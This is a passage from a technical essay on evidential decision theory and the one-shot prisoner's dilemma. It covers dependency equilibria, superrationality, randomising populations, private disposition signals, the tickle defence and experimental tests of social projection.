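To get 4.2 each, the players have to apply the concept to biases instead. Suppose each player's action is to set its coin's bias b, and the coins then land independently. Treutlein's extension to continuous sets of actions allows this. Both players setting 0.8 is now a definite outcome, like mutual cooperation in the original game. It pays 4.2 each, while the only Nash equilibrium, in which both set 0, pays 1 each. Both setting 0.8 is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

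Copies who expect to match have suitable beliefs to support it, since no other shared bias pays as much.

Independent mixing at 0.8 is thus stable if a button carries out the result of the toss, leaving the players to choose only their coins' biases. If they can still choose an action after seeing how their coins land, the test over actions applies. Independent mixing fails that test unless the players treat overriding a coin as further evidence about each other.

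However, every other common bias is also a dependency equilibrium. The payoff 1 + 8b − 5b² is at least 1 for every b from 0 to 1, so by the same theorem both players could settle on, say, 0.3 and get 2.95 each. They could also settle on unequal biases, such as 0.5 and 0.9, with expected payoffs of 6.35 and 2.35 respectively. Both do better than with mutual defection, and each can keep its bias if it believes that a player who changed its bias would find the other's set to 0.

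Such beliefs would be strange for exact copies, who should expect to match. If each player expects the other to match whatever bias it chooses, 0.8 is the only equilibrium. But then the assumption that they match already determines the answer, and checking for equilibrium only confirms it.

### Choosing among the equilibria

Dependency equilibrium therefore can't determine the best p, whether the players choose actions or biases. Treutlein acknowledges that it barely constrains the possible outcomes. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) contrasts the isolated Nash equilibria of a typical game with its dependency equilibria, which form a set of many dimensions. By the formula given there, a typical two-player game leaves one free parameter when each player has two actions, like p in the running example, and four when each has three.

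The same work describes a concept between the two, conditional independence equilibrium, which requires some players' actions to be independent given the actions of others. It adds nothing new in two-player games, because there is no third player's action to condition on.

Spohn warned that computing dependency equilibria seemed "a messy business", because the equations are no longer linear. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software that generates these equations for a given game, and reports that for two players with two actions each, the equations typically describe a curve. Even if both players know the whole curve, they still need a reason to pick the same point on it.

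They could agree to choose whichever equilibrium is best for both. If they are choosing actions, this means certain cooperation, and if they are choosing shared biases, it means a bias of 0.8. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, formalise this idea by defining a superrational profile as one where all players use the same strategy and no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. They prove that every symmetric game has at least one superrational profile, whether or not mixed strategies are allowed.

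Allowing mixed strategies can change which choices are superrational. One of their games pays two players 1 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. If the players can't randomise, they get nothing whichever action they share, so both actions count as superrational. If they can flip independent biased coins, the only superrational bias is 1/2, which gives each player an expected payoff of 0.5.

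Tohmé and Viglizzo get a definite answer by ruling out every profile in which the players choose differently. Their method therefore gives no answer for a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see boxing or ballet, since no shared choice is best for both. Spohn's concept covers such games because it doesn't require the players to be in the same situation, but it has several equilibria there too.

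For players with different interests, Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He shows that this solution is a dependency equilibrium in his model of distant agents if the fallback is a Nash equilibrium. His model assumes additive payoffs, but one can apply the same rule to two players in the running example who set independent coins and both defect if they don't agree. The product is then greatest when both set their coins to 0.8, and each gains 3.2.

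Each of these rules selects an equilibrium only if every player uses it. Treutlein points out that both Nash and dependency equilibrium assume that the players have the same beliefs about what everyone will do. He considers this too restrictive unless some process, such as repeated interaction or players simulating each other, gives them a common belief. If Alice thinks her choice and Bob's are probably linked and Bob thinks they probably aren't, no single joint distribution describes what both believe.

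### A population in place of a player

In the running example, each value of p corresponds to a different correlation between the players' actions. If something outside the players' beliefs fixed the correlation, it would also fix p. How members of a population meet can fix the correlation.

In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms argues that Jeffrey's evidential theory provides the right framework for evolution when individuals don't meet at random. If they do meet at random, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, so one can calculate each type's expected fitness from the proportions in the whole population. But if offspring stay near their parents, for example, cooperators will meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. A cooperator's expected fitness then depends on the conditional probability that an individual's partner is a cooperator, given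 that the individual is one. The formula for V(a) stays the same, with fitness in place of utility.

No individual in such a population has to treat its behaviour as evidence of anything. P(b | a) is a frequency that an observer could count. A person deciding what to do could use the same frequencies only if they didn't already know their own type.

Suppose that with probability e an individual meets its own type, and that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Let e be 0.5 and let p be the share of cooperators. The expected payoffs are

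cooperator: 4(0.5 + 0.5p) = 2 + 2p

defector: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5(1 + 9p) = 1 + 4.5p.

The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.4, where cooperators and defectors both get 2.8. If fewer than 40 per cent cooperate, cooperators get more than defectors and their share grows. If more than 40 per cent cooperate, their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent cooperators.

This is the symmetric dependency equilibrium at p = 0.4, where the payoff 4(1 + 8p)/(4 + 5p) is also 2.8. Here e sets the correlation, so the rate of cooperation is no longer free to vary. For e between 1/4 and 2/3, the share of cooperators settles at (4e − 1)/(5(1 − e)). Everyone ends up defecting below that range and cooperating above it.

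### When individuals randomise

Individuals might instead inherit a bias and each toss their own coin whenever they meet someone. With e still at 0.5, an individual with bias b in a population where the others have bias p expects

0.5(1 + 8b − 5b²) + 0.5(1 + 9p − b(1 + 5p)).

The first half of the formula covers an individual's meetings with others who share its bias, and the second half covers its meetings with random members of the population. An evidential player with a one-half chance of being linked to the other player would use the same formula. The individual's expected payoff is highest when its bias is b = 0.7 − 0.5p, where p is the population's bias. The population settles when its members already have this best bias, so p = 0.7 − 0.5p, which gives p = 7/15, or about 0.47. Each individual's expected payoff is then 1 + 8p − 5p², or about 3.64.

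When the population's bias is below 7/15, newcomers with a slightly higher bias do better than the rest, and when it is above 7/15, newcomers with a slightly lower bias do. Once the population has reached 7/15, no other bias does as well. A rare individual who always cooperated would get about 2.93, and one who always defected would get 3.1.

The randomisers cooperate only about 7 percentage points more often than the population of cooperators and defectors, but their payoff is 30 per cent higher. Even if they cooperated exactly 40 per cent of the time, as that population does, they would get 3.4 instead of its 2.8. This is because two relatives who always make the same choice as each other get either 4 each or 1 each, while two who randomise independently sometimes make different choices and get 10 between them.

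Randomisers can also invade a population that has settled at 40 per cent cooperators, so this mixture of fixed types is stable only if nobody randomises. A rare newcomer with bias b would get 2.8 + 2.5b(1 − b), which is more than anyone else gets unless b is 0 or 1. With a fair coin, it would get about 3.43.

For other values of e, the randomisers' bias settles at (9e − 1)/(5(1 + e)), or at 0 if that is negative.

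| Probability of meeting one's own type (e) | Share of cooperators among fixed types | Their average payoff | Bias of randomisers | Their average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 0.47 | 3.64 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 4.19 |

At e = 0.2, cooperation dies out among fixed types, but randomisers cooperate 13 per cent of the time and get almost twice the fixed types' payoff. Randomisers maintain some cooperation whenever e is above 1/9, while fixed types do so only when it is above 1/4. At e = 0.9, randomisers cooperate less often than fixed types but still get a higher payoff.

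*How mixed strategies make a difference in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* (2025), published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, argues against the common view that mixed strategies hardly matter in this game. It holds that they play a role in the emergence of cooperation and can even stabilise some cooperation under conditions where people had thought it impossible. The range from 1/9 to 1/4 in the running example is one such case. The standard result against mixing in a dominated action doesn't apply here because a higher bias comes with more cooperative partners.

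The effect also occurs without the running example's unusually high temptation. Randomisers can invade a stable mixture of fixed types whenever the split payoffs sum to more than R + P. This is a weaker condition than a sum above 2R, and Hofstadter's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 meet it. With those payoffs, fixed types maintain some cooperation only if e is above 1/3, but randomisers do so if e is above 1/4.

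Randomising can also make such a population worse off. At e = 0.6 and with Hofstadter's payoffs, fixed types would all end up cooperating and get 3 each. A newcomer who defected one time in six would get slightly more than 3, so randomisers could invade. The population would settle at a bias of 0.875 and an average payoff of about 2.86. Superrational players with these payoffs would always cooperate, whereas the newcomer gains by sometimes defecting, partly at the expense of the unrelated cooperators it meets 40 per cent of the time.

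Similarly, Bruner argues in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that in some social dilemmas, a stronger tendency for like to meet like can stabilise inefficient outcomes that would otherwise be out of reach. This doesn't happen in the running example, where raising e never lowers the average payoff of either population.

The randomisers' advantage also depends on partners being matched by the bias of their coins rather than by the actions they take. If individuals about to cooperate tended to pair up instead, a randomiser would never do better than the more successful of the two fixed types.

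## Fixing the expected share of cooperators with private disposition signals

The running example has a dependency equilibrium for every overall rate of cooperation, so something besides the players' beliefs has to fix the rate. The way individuals meet can fix it in an evolving population, and private information about their own inclinations can fix it among agents who reason about what to do.

Suppose that each member of a large group feels inclined either to cooperate or to defect. Nobody can observe anyone else's inclination, but everyone knows that the inclinations are independent and that each favours cooperation with probability π. Each agent treats its inclination as a signal and considers the rule "follow your signal". If everyone follows the rule, the expected share of cooperators is π, and two agents who meet at random behave like players with private coins of bias π, even though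 nobody tosses a coin. Before it learns its signal, each agent's expected payoff is 1 + 8π − 5π², which is highest when π is 0.8.

Players with coins can choose the coin's bias, but these agents can't choose π. They can only choose whether to follow their signal once they have it, so the expected share of cooperators is π only if agents are willing to follow whichever signal they get.

### Definite choices that look random

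Harsanyi's result of 1973, the purification theorem, shows how private information can replace a coin. In Chicken, suppose that swerving carries an extra cost that only the driver knows, and that this cost is equally likely to take any value between −A and A. If the other driver swerves with probability q, a driver does better by swerving when the cost is below 9 − 10q. In equilibrium, q must also be the probability that a driver's cost is below that cutoff, which gives

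q = (9 + A) / (10 + 2A).

The value of q is 0.83 when A is 1 and 0.89 when A is 0.1. As A shrinks towards zero, q approaches 0.9, the bias in the game's mixed equilibrium. Every driver has a single best action, except one whose cost is exactly at the cutoff, but the drivers seem to an observer to be randomising. Harsanyi's proof assumes that the players' private variations are independent.

Small private variations can't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because purification doesn't work for mixtures that include a dominated action. If agents differed in a private bonus for cooperating, nobody would cooperate for a bonus below 1, since cooperating always lowers their payoff by at least 1. For 80 per cent of them to cooperate, that many would need a bonus of at least 5, which is more than they get from mutual cooperation.

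The signal model uses Harsanyi's idea that private information determines each agent's action, and Aumann's idea that the probability describes other people's uncertainty about an agent who knows what it will do. It also draws on the population reading of mixed strategies, which Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace to Rosenthal. None of these ideas gives an agent a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The model adds one by letting agents treat their own response to a signal as evidence of how others respond.

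### Whether agents follow their signals

An agent who feels inclined to cooperate has to decide whether to act on that inclination. Its decision is plausibly evidence about others who feel the same inclination and face the same decision, but it may be no evidence about those who feel inclined to defect. Oesterheld gives a general reason for this: if you act only because of some consideration, your action is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that consideration.

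Suppose an agent expects everyone who shares its signal to act as it does, and everyone with the other signal to follow the rule. If an agent with a "cooperate" signal follows it, it meets a cooperator with probability π, so its expected payoff is 4π. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It should therefore follow the signal if π is at least 1/4.

An agent with a "defect" signal expects 10π + (1 − π), or 1 + 9π, if it follows the signal. If it cooperates, everyone cooperates and it gets 4. It should therefore follow the signal if π is at least 1/3, in which case agents with a "cooperate" signal are also willing to follow theirs.

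| Probability of a "cooperate" signal (π) | Obeying "cooperate" | Disobeying "cooperate" | Obeying "defect" | Disobeying "defect" | Average if all obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 8.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 1 | 9.55 | 4 | 4.09 |

The best value, 0.8, is well inside this range. For other prisoner's dilemmas, π must be at least as large as both (P − S)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With Hofstadter's payoffs (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), agents obey if π is at least 1/2, but they would do best with π = 1, where the signals would serve no purpose.

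A causal agent with a "cooperate" signal defects whatever π is, just as it would disobey Aumann's chance device if told to cooperate.

Evidential agents will also disobey their signals if they have different views about whom their choices are evidence about. If an agent thinks that everyone will do as it does, whatever their signal, it expects 4 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Agents with "defect" signals therefore cooperate too, and the signals have no effect. If agents with the same signal make the same choice only some of the time, those with "cooperate" signals may defect. At π = 0.8, the probability of a match must be at least about 0.69 for them to cooperate, the same as for a player tempted to override a coin.

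The signals let agents act differently without letting them decide who gets the better role. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who proposes the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If this reasoning worked for Dennis, every other participant could use it to exempt themselves too. An agent with a "defect" signal has a better justification for defecting than Dennis, because it didn't choose its signal and most of the others have a different one. But an agent with a "cooperate" signal might persuade itself that it felt inclined to defect. If others with the same signal did the same, they would all get a payoff of 1.

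### Which group cooperates

The obedience test works the same way for any private feature that divides the agents into two groups of known size. The agents could instead follow the reverse rule, so that those inclined to defect cooperate and those inclined to cooperate defect. By the same calculation, this rule is stable if π is at most 2/3. When π is between 1/3 and 2/3, both rules are stable, and the expected share of cooperators could be either π or 1 − π. In that range, knowing π fixes the expected share only if the agents also have some reason to follow their inclinations rather than reverse them.

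Universal cooperation isn't stable for any π strictly between 0 and 1, because at least one of the two groups contains less than two thirds of the agents. If that group's members all defected while everyone else cooperated, each would expect more than the 4 they get from universal cooperation. Universal defection isn't stable either, because at least one group contains more than a quarter of the agents, and its members would do better if they all cooperated.

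The assumption that nobody has a coin also matters. At π = 0.8, agents with "cooperate" signals expect a payoff of 3.2 from obeying. If they could toss private coins and expected others with the same signal to set the same bias, they would prefer to cooperate with probability 0.775, for an expected payoff of about 3.40. Only 62 per cent of the whole group would then cooperate, and the average payoff would fall from 4.2 to about 4.04. Randomising again makes the group worse off because the signals already divide the agents in the best proportion. But an agent with a "cooperate" signal takes the other agents' "defect" signals as given, and so wants some chance of defecting too. Obeying the signals is the best policy before they arrive, but it is stable afterwards only if the agents can't randomise or if they stick to the earlier policy.

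### A model with private types

*Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski 2017) analyses a related model in which private information also fixes the expected share of cooperators. Each player has a private type α between 0 and 1, drawn independently from a known distribution, and believes that the other will match its action with probability α and otherwise choose independently. Daley and Sadowski regard this belief as a mistake about influence, but note that in the games they study such a player behaves just as an evidential reasoner would.

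They prove that in any symmetric equilibrium, players whose type is above some cutoff cooperate and players below it defect. A player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. With the running example's payoffs and a share q of cooperators, the cutoff is (1 + 5q)/(4 + 5q), the same threshold that Buhler's formula gives. If every type from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the share of players above the cutoff equals q when q is about 0.47, so the expected share of cooperators is about 47 per cent. For 80 per cent to cooperate, 80 per cent of the players would need a type above 0.625.

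In the running example, there is only one equilibrium share for any distribution of types. A defector gains 6 against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector, so the more people defect, the less attractive defection becomes. In games where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, there can be several equilibria, because players may all be willing to cooperate if they expect the others to, but prefer to defect if they expect the others to defect. Daley and Sadowski give a condition on the distribution of types that rules out multiple equilibria.

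The distribution of types also has testable consequences. Daley and Sadowski state five conditions on how people choose across different prisoner's dilemmas, and prove that people who satisfy them behave exactly as the model predicts. One condition is that a person who is willing to defect doesn't start cooperating when the gains from defecting increase. An observer can work out a person's type, and what proportion of others that person believes to have lower types, from the payoffs at which the person switches between cooperating and defecting. *A Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking can explain observed cooperation* (Masel, 2007) applies a similar idea to the public good game, in which group members decide how much to contribute.

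Daley and Sadowski's players don't need a separate rule about following a signal. A low type defects because it thinks the other player is unlikely to match its choice, and a high type cooperates because it thinks a match is likely. In the signal model, agents with different signals may be equally confident that others reason as they do, so only this model can explain why agents who are certain of their links would divide into cooperators and defectors. The explanation assumes that each agent is linked only to those with the same signal, which needs more defence than assuming that agents vary in confidence.

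### When nobody is sure how common each signal is

Agents may not know π exactly. Suppose they have a Beta(4,1) prior, which is equivalent to starting with no information and counting four "cooperate" signals and one "defect" signal. Its mean is 4/5. Each agent then adds its own signal to the count, so a "cooperate" signal raises its expected share of cooperators from 4/5 to 5/6, and a "defect" signal lowers it to 4/6.

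Agents are still willing to obey either signal. An agent with a "cooperate" signal expects 4 × 5/6, or about 3.33, from obeying and 1 from disobeying. An agent with a "defect" signal expects 1 + 9 × 2/3, or 7, from obeying and 4 from disobeying. The average payoff falls from 4.2 to about 4.07 because the signals are now correlated in the agents' beliefs, which makes a lone defector less likely.

How much an agent learns from its own signal depends on its prior. If it had started with the equivalent of forty "cooperate" signals and ten "defect" signals, its estimate would move only from 0.8 to 0.804 or 0.784. Oesterheld describes someone who thinks that about 0.1 per cent of the agents who have considered superrational cooperation practise it, and who then learns that one randomly chosen agent does. He thinks this person should raise the estimate slightly. If the prior is equivalent to a thousand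 observations, the estimate roughly doubles. If it is equivalent to a hundred thousand, the estimate rises only to about 0.101 per cent.

The signal changes the agent's estimate before the agent decides. An agent who feels inclined to cooperate already expects 5/6 of the others to feel the same way, so it can't count the rise from 0.8 to 5/6 as a benefit of acting on the inclination. Even if an agent could discover its inclination only by acting, its expected payoff would be 3.33 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. With a mean of 0.8, evidence about π alone would favour cooperation only if the correlation between two agents' signals were at least 5/8, and here it is 1/6. In the signal model, the reason to cooperate is that the agent's response to its signal is evidence of how others with the same signal will respond.

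### Inclinations and settled dispositions

If an agent knows its disposition, and that disposition determines what it will do, then its action reveals nothing new about anyone. This is the idea behind Ellery Eells's tickle defence of evidential decision theory. The "tickle" is an inner sign, such as a craving, that reveals a hidden cause before the agent acts.

Oesterheld illustrates the defence with a case by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, but chewing gum gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, abscesses kill 89 per cent of those who chew gum and 99 per cent of those who don't. For everyone else, the figures are 8 per cent and 11 per cent. As with the craving to smoke, someone who has noticed a desire for gum already has the evidence that they may carry the gene, and chewing will only reduce the risk.

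Suppose an agent with the Beta(4,1) prior knows that it has a settled disposition to cooperate. Whether it cooperates or defects, it expects 5/6 of the others to cooperate, so cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting 8.5. The known disposition screens off the action, so defecting is the better choice under both evidential and causal decision theory.

One reply is that the agent can't use this advice. If its disposition settles what it does, it will cooperate anyway. The value of 8.5 depends on what others do if the agent defects, and the agent should give defecting zero probability. If it could defect, its disposition was only an inclination, and how it responds to that inclination may still be evidence about how others respond to theirs.

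A defender can apply the argument again, as Eells and Jeffrey did, to the beliefs and desires that determine how the agent responds to its inclination. Philosophers call this version the metatickle defence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* places it between a stubborn defence of evidential theory and the view that only causal theories handle every Newcomb-like problem correctly, because the metatickle defence tries to answer the objections without revising evidential theory.

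The metatickle defence requires far more self-knowledge than noticing a craving. Huttegger's models of deliberation give it wider support than Skyrms's did, but he calls his own proposal modest. In unstable problems such as Death in Damascus, his approach may not give a settled answer, depending on which inner state counts as the tickle.

One could also design an agent that can never know in advance what it will do, because whenever it proves that it will take a particular action, it takes a different one. This rule prevents the agent from using a proof about its own behaviour to screen off its choice. The rule seems strange for a person to follow, but it shows that rational calculation alone doesn't guarantee the self-knowledge that the defence needs.

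Oesterheld gives a different reply, based on where the correlation comes from. In the gum case, a gene influences the decision. When two agents reason alike, their decisions match because of that shared reasoning, and he suggests treating this as a logical link. Some decision theories, including Spohn's and Yudkowsky's, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a similar reasoner. On this view, accepting the tickle defence in medical cases doesn't commit an agent to defecting against its copy.

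The tickle defence is convincing about an agent's evidence about π, because the agent's inclination already contains that evidence. It is less convincing about the link between agents' responses, especially if they haven't finished reasoning. While an agent is still deciding, it may know its inclination but not its final decision, so it can still learn from the decision.

### The expected share and its spread

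A group of 100 agents with an expected share of 0.8 may not contain exactly 80 cooperators. If their signals are independent and π is known, the standard deviation of the share is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, and the number of cooperators will be between 70 and 90 about 99 per cent of the time. If all the agents always take the same action, everyone cooperates four times in five and nobody does otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.4.

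Uncertainty about π produces a spread between these two. If the actions of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the share is 0.16 × (1 + 99ρ)/100. The Beta(4,1) prior gives a correlation of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. The payoffs below, for two agents who meet at random, equal 4.2 − 0.8ρ.

| How the actions of 100 agents are related | Expected share | Standard deviation | Expected payoff |
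|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with π equal to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| Signals independent given π, with a Beta(4,1) prior | 0.8 | 0.17 | 4.07 |
| Always identical | 0.8 | 0.40 | 3.4 |

A larger group reduces the spread only if the actions are not too strongly correlated. With a million agents, the standard deviation would be 0.0004 if the signals were independent, but still about 0.16 under the Beta(4,1) prior, because a larger group averages out differences between agents but doesn't remove uncertainty about π.

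The spread affects more than the average payoff in pairs. Suppose a project succeeds only if at least 90 of the 100 agents cooperate. Its chance of success is about 0.6 per cent with independent signals and 80 per cent if the agents always act alike. If the project needs only 70 cooperators, the chance is over 99 per cent with independent signals and still 80 per cent if the agents always act alike. An agent who cares about such a threshold needs to know both the expected share of cooperators and how the agents' actions are correlated.

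The argument that many weak, mostly independent links can justify cooperation in a large universe relies on the same distinction. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each independently blue with probability 1/1,000. The expected number of blue balls is 1,000, with a standard deviation of only about 32.

Negative correlation would raise the payoff in the running example because fewer pairs would defect together. But Oesterheld shows that in a group of n agents, the average covariance between two agents' decisions can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)), where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. This is because many agents can't all disagree with each other. With 100 agents and an expected share of 0.8, the best arrangement is for exactly 80 to cooperate every time. This would raise the expected payoff only from 4.2 to about 4.208, so independent signals come very close to the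 best that private roles can achieve in a large group.

### Agents who reason differently

The "defect" signals in the model go to evidential agents, who would cooperate if π were too low. In practice, many defectors may not treat their choices as evidence. Treutlein allows for this by dividing each type of agent into two subtypes, cooperators and non-cooperators. Cooperators use the same or an equivalent decision procedure and choose by conditional expected utility. Non-cooperators are all the other agents, and their actions are independent of the cooperators' actions.

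A cooperator here is an agent who reasons in a particular way and may still defect. In the running example, suppose a share k of the agents belong to the cooperator subtype and the others always defect. By Buhler's formula, a cooperator who can't randomise then cooperates if k is at least 1/4. If k is below 1/4, nobody cooperates. The second part of the obedience test, which required π to be at least 1/3, no longer applies, because the non-cooperators would defect anyway.

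In Treutlein's model of distant agents, the total share of non-cooperators matters much less, since even a small fraction of a very large number of agents can provide large benefits. The important factor is how the cooperators are distributed among agents with different values. Suppose half of all agents share your values, and you think 90 per cent of them reason as you do, but only 10 per cent of the other half do. Then only one in ten of the agents who reason as you do has different values, instead of one in two. Your choice is mostly evidence about agents who already want what you want, so there is less to gain from trade.

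Treutlein shows that adjusting the probabilities of the types themselves gives the same result without subtypes. He also doubts that the two subtypes would be completely independent. A cooperator might think, for instance, that its own cooperation makes others more likely to defect. In the signal model, this belief would weaken the case for obeying a "cooperate" signal.

Agents can be more or less alike, but Treutlein, like Buhler, treats a partial link as uncertainty about a full one. In *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)*, a discussion he cites, one commenter suggests that two fully specified decision procedures are always either logically identical or not. Correlations would then vary smoothly only because we are unsure which procedures the agents use and what situations they face. The commenter worries that, on this view, humans might never correlate with anything.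 Another participant points out that matching actions alone don't give you enough reason to cooperate. If you always cooperate, your actions match those of a program that cooperates unconditionally, but you would do better to defect against it.

### Dispositions that others can see

Keeping the signals private protects the link between the agents' choices. Oesterheld illustrates his claim that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" with a donation game in which a postal worker, who predicts the players almost perfectly, tells you as you post your reply that 18 of the 19 others will defect. Your own choice is then little evidence about theirs. With $2 from the one cooperator, you would get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. You would also get more by defecting if he had said that everyone else would cooperate. If he tells all the players his predictions, they all have reason to defect.

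Other writers have argued that visible dispositions help people cooperate. The philosopher David Gauthier holds that a rational person would want to become, and be known as, a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with others of the same disposition and defects against everyone else. The economist Robert Frank argues that evolution would have favoured physical traits that reliably reveal a person's disposition. One piece of evidence is that people find it hard to lie without their facial expressions giving them away.

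Visible dispositions give people a causal reason to become cooperators, which private signals do not. Partners can see a constrained maximiser's disposition, so having it causes other constrained maximisers to cooperate. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group are constrained maximisers, the rest always defect and pairs meet at random. In the running example, a constrained maximiser expects 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2, or 3.4, while a defector gets 1. With private signals and the same proportions, cooperators expect 3.2 and defectors 8.2, so each agent is better off with a "defect" signal.

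In *Observable Strategies*, Wärneryd (2009) raises a logical problem for this proposal. A complete disposition must specify what to do against every possible disposition, including itself. But for any list of dispositions, one can define a new disposition that responds to each one listed by doing the opposite of what the listed disposition does against itself. The new disposition can't be on the list, so no list is complete. Players therefore can't be free to adopt any logically possible disposition and also observe each other's dispositions perfectly.

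Wärneryd avoids the problem by letting players see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. For example, one class might contain only the strategy "cooperate with members of this class and defect against everyone else", and a second class all the other strategies. Two players who both choose the first strategy cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. He proves that a suitable choice of classes can support payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible combination that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the running example, this includes payoffs close to 5 each, which players with independent private signals can't reach.

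Wärneryd doubts that evolution would produce reliable signs of this kind in people. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, defectors with green beards would have an advantage. In the group with 80 per cent constrained maximisers, a rare defector who looked like one of them would expect a payoff of 8.2, the same as a defector gets when nobody can see anyone's disposition.

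## Comparing the predicted shares with experiments

If people treat their own choices as evidence about others, calculations like those above should predict how many of them cooperate. Psychologists call the underlying tendency "social projection", meaning that people expect others, especially members of their own group, to share their preferences, beliefs and behaviour. Researchers largely agree that people project after choosing, but disagree about whether people also project beforehand to decide what to choose.

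### Two equilibrium concepts for human players

The economists al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015), in *Evidential Equilibria*, model this second kind of projection with a social projection function. The function maps each strategy a player might choose to the strategy that player expects from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, it maps the player's own bias p to an expected bias q. If the function is constant, the player reasons causally, because the player's choice doesn't change what they expect the other to do. If it is the identity function, q always equals p.

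Two players are in an evidential equilibrium if each has chosen the best strategy given its own function. Their expectations may be wrong. A player with the identity function may cooperate with someone who always defects, and the pair is still in equilibrium. The equilibrium is consistent only if both players' expectations turn out to be correct. (In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a joint distribution from the start.)

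The function links the players' biases, not their actions. Once a player has chosen p, al-Nowaihi and Dhami multiply the two players' probabilities as if they tossed independent coins. In the running example, the identity function therefore leads both players to a bias of 0.8. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's own example has payoffs of 8 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defects. The expected payoff is then 4 + 2p + 2p², which is highest at p = 1, so the players in that example never need to mix.

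In many experiments about half of the participants cooperate, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami suggest that some people reason evidentially and others causally. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any rate of cooperation can be explained by assuming the right proportion of evidential reasoners. If half of the players in the running example used the identity function and the rest defected, 40 per cent of choices would be to cooperate. If the evidential players knew that half of the others always defect, they would lower their bias to 0.7 and the share would be 35 per cent. The choice of function makes the theory even more flexible. In a game where two players each demand a share of a cake, al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that suitable functions can make any division of the whole cake a consistent equilibrium, as long as both players get something.

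Co-action equilibrium removes this freedom by assuming the identity function for everyone. Each player chooses the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if all the others chose the same one, as Berger (2018) explains in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*. V. Sasidevan and Deepak Dhar proposed the concept in 2014 for a game in which players want to be in the minority, and Sasidevan and Sitabhra Sinha then applied it to symmetric two-player games. For the prisoner's dilemma, it gives the same formula as linked biases with independent devices, which yields 0.8 in the running example.

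Sasidevan and Sinha thought this might explain why people cooperate less when the temptation to defect is higher. However, the predicted share stays at 100 per cent until the split payoffs sum to more than twice the reward for mutual cooperation, and it always stays above one half. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, and found cooperation rates from 23 to 60 per cent. Co-action equilibrium can't explain a rate of 23 per cent if everyone projects.

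### The minimizer game

Supporters of social projection had mostly used it to explain results they already knew. Berger wanted to test a prediction made in advance, in a game where players who project have to randomise. In 2016 he ran the experiment with 434 students in eleven classes at WU Vienna. None of the students had taken a course in game theory.

In his binary minimizer game, each student in a class privately picks a low or a high cash prize. The less popular prize goes to a randomly selected student who picked it. A coin toss settles ties.

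A student who doesn't project should pick whichever prize fewer others will pick. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, slightly less than half of the class picks the low prize, because a better chance of winning has to make up for its lower value. If a student expects everyone to share their bias, then being sure to pick one prize means that nobody is in the minority and nobody wins. The best common bias strongly favours the low prize, but leaves enough chance of picking the high prize that at least one student nearly always does. The students who pick the high prize are few enough that they are nearly always in the minority.

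| Prizes | Students | Picking the low prize in Nash equilibrium | In co-action equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 and €60 | 206 | 49% | 77% | 41% |
| €20 and €100 | 228 | 43% | 78% | 25% |

In ten classes most students picked the high prize, and the eleventh class split evenly. The shares differed significantly from the co-action prediction in every class. The pooled results also differed from the Nash prediction, but in the opposite direction to what social projection would produce. Berger concluded that there was no evidence of social projection. The students' choices also cost them money. In all six classes offered €20 and €100, the winner got €20. If every student had chosen the low prize with a probability of 78 per cent, the winner would almost always have got €100.

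This is strong evidence that most of the students weren't choosing the best common bias. Even if everyone else in the €20 and €100 classes picked €100, only about a third of the students could have been mixing in the predicted way. The experiment doesn't test linked actions, because a student who expects the whole class to match their choice expects to win nothing either way, so linked actions give no reason to prefer either prize. The students also had no coins and each made only one choice, so the results can't show whether any of them randomised.

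Berger offers a possible defence of projection. Finding the best common bias in this game takes a computer, but projection is most plausible as a quick rule of thumb, so people might only compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, without considering mixtures. Projection could then still explain cooperation in simple dilemmas, but it would no longer predict 0.8 in the running example, because someone who compares only the two pure actions would always cooperate.

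Models of error and limited foresight didn't fit the results either. A model in which people think only a few steps ahead predicts that about 50 per cent will pick the low prize in both treatments, and another that allows for noisy choices gives shares close to the Nash prediction.

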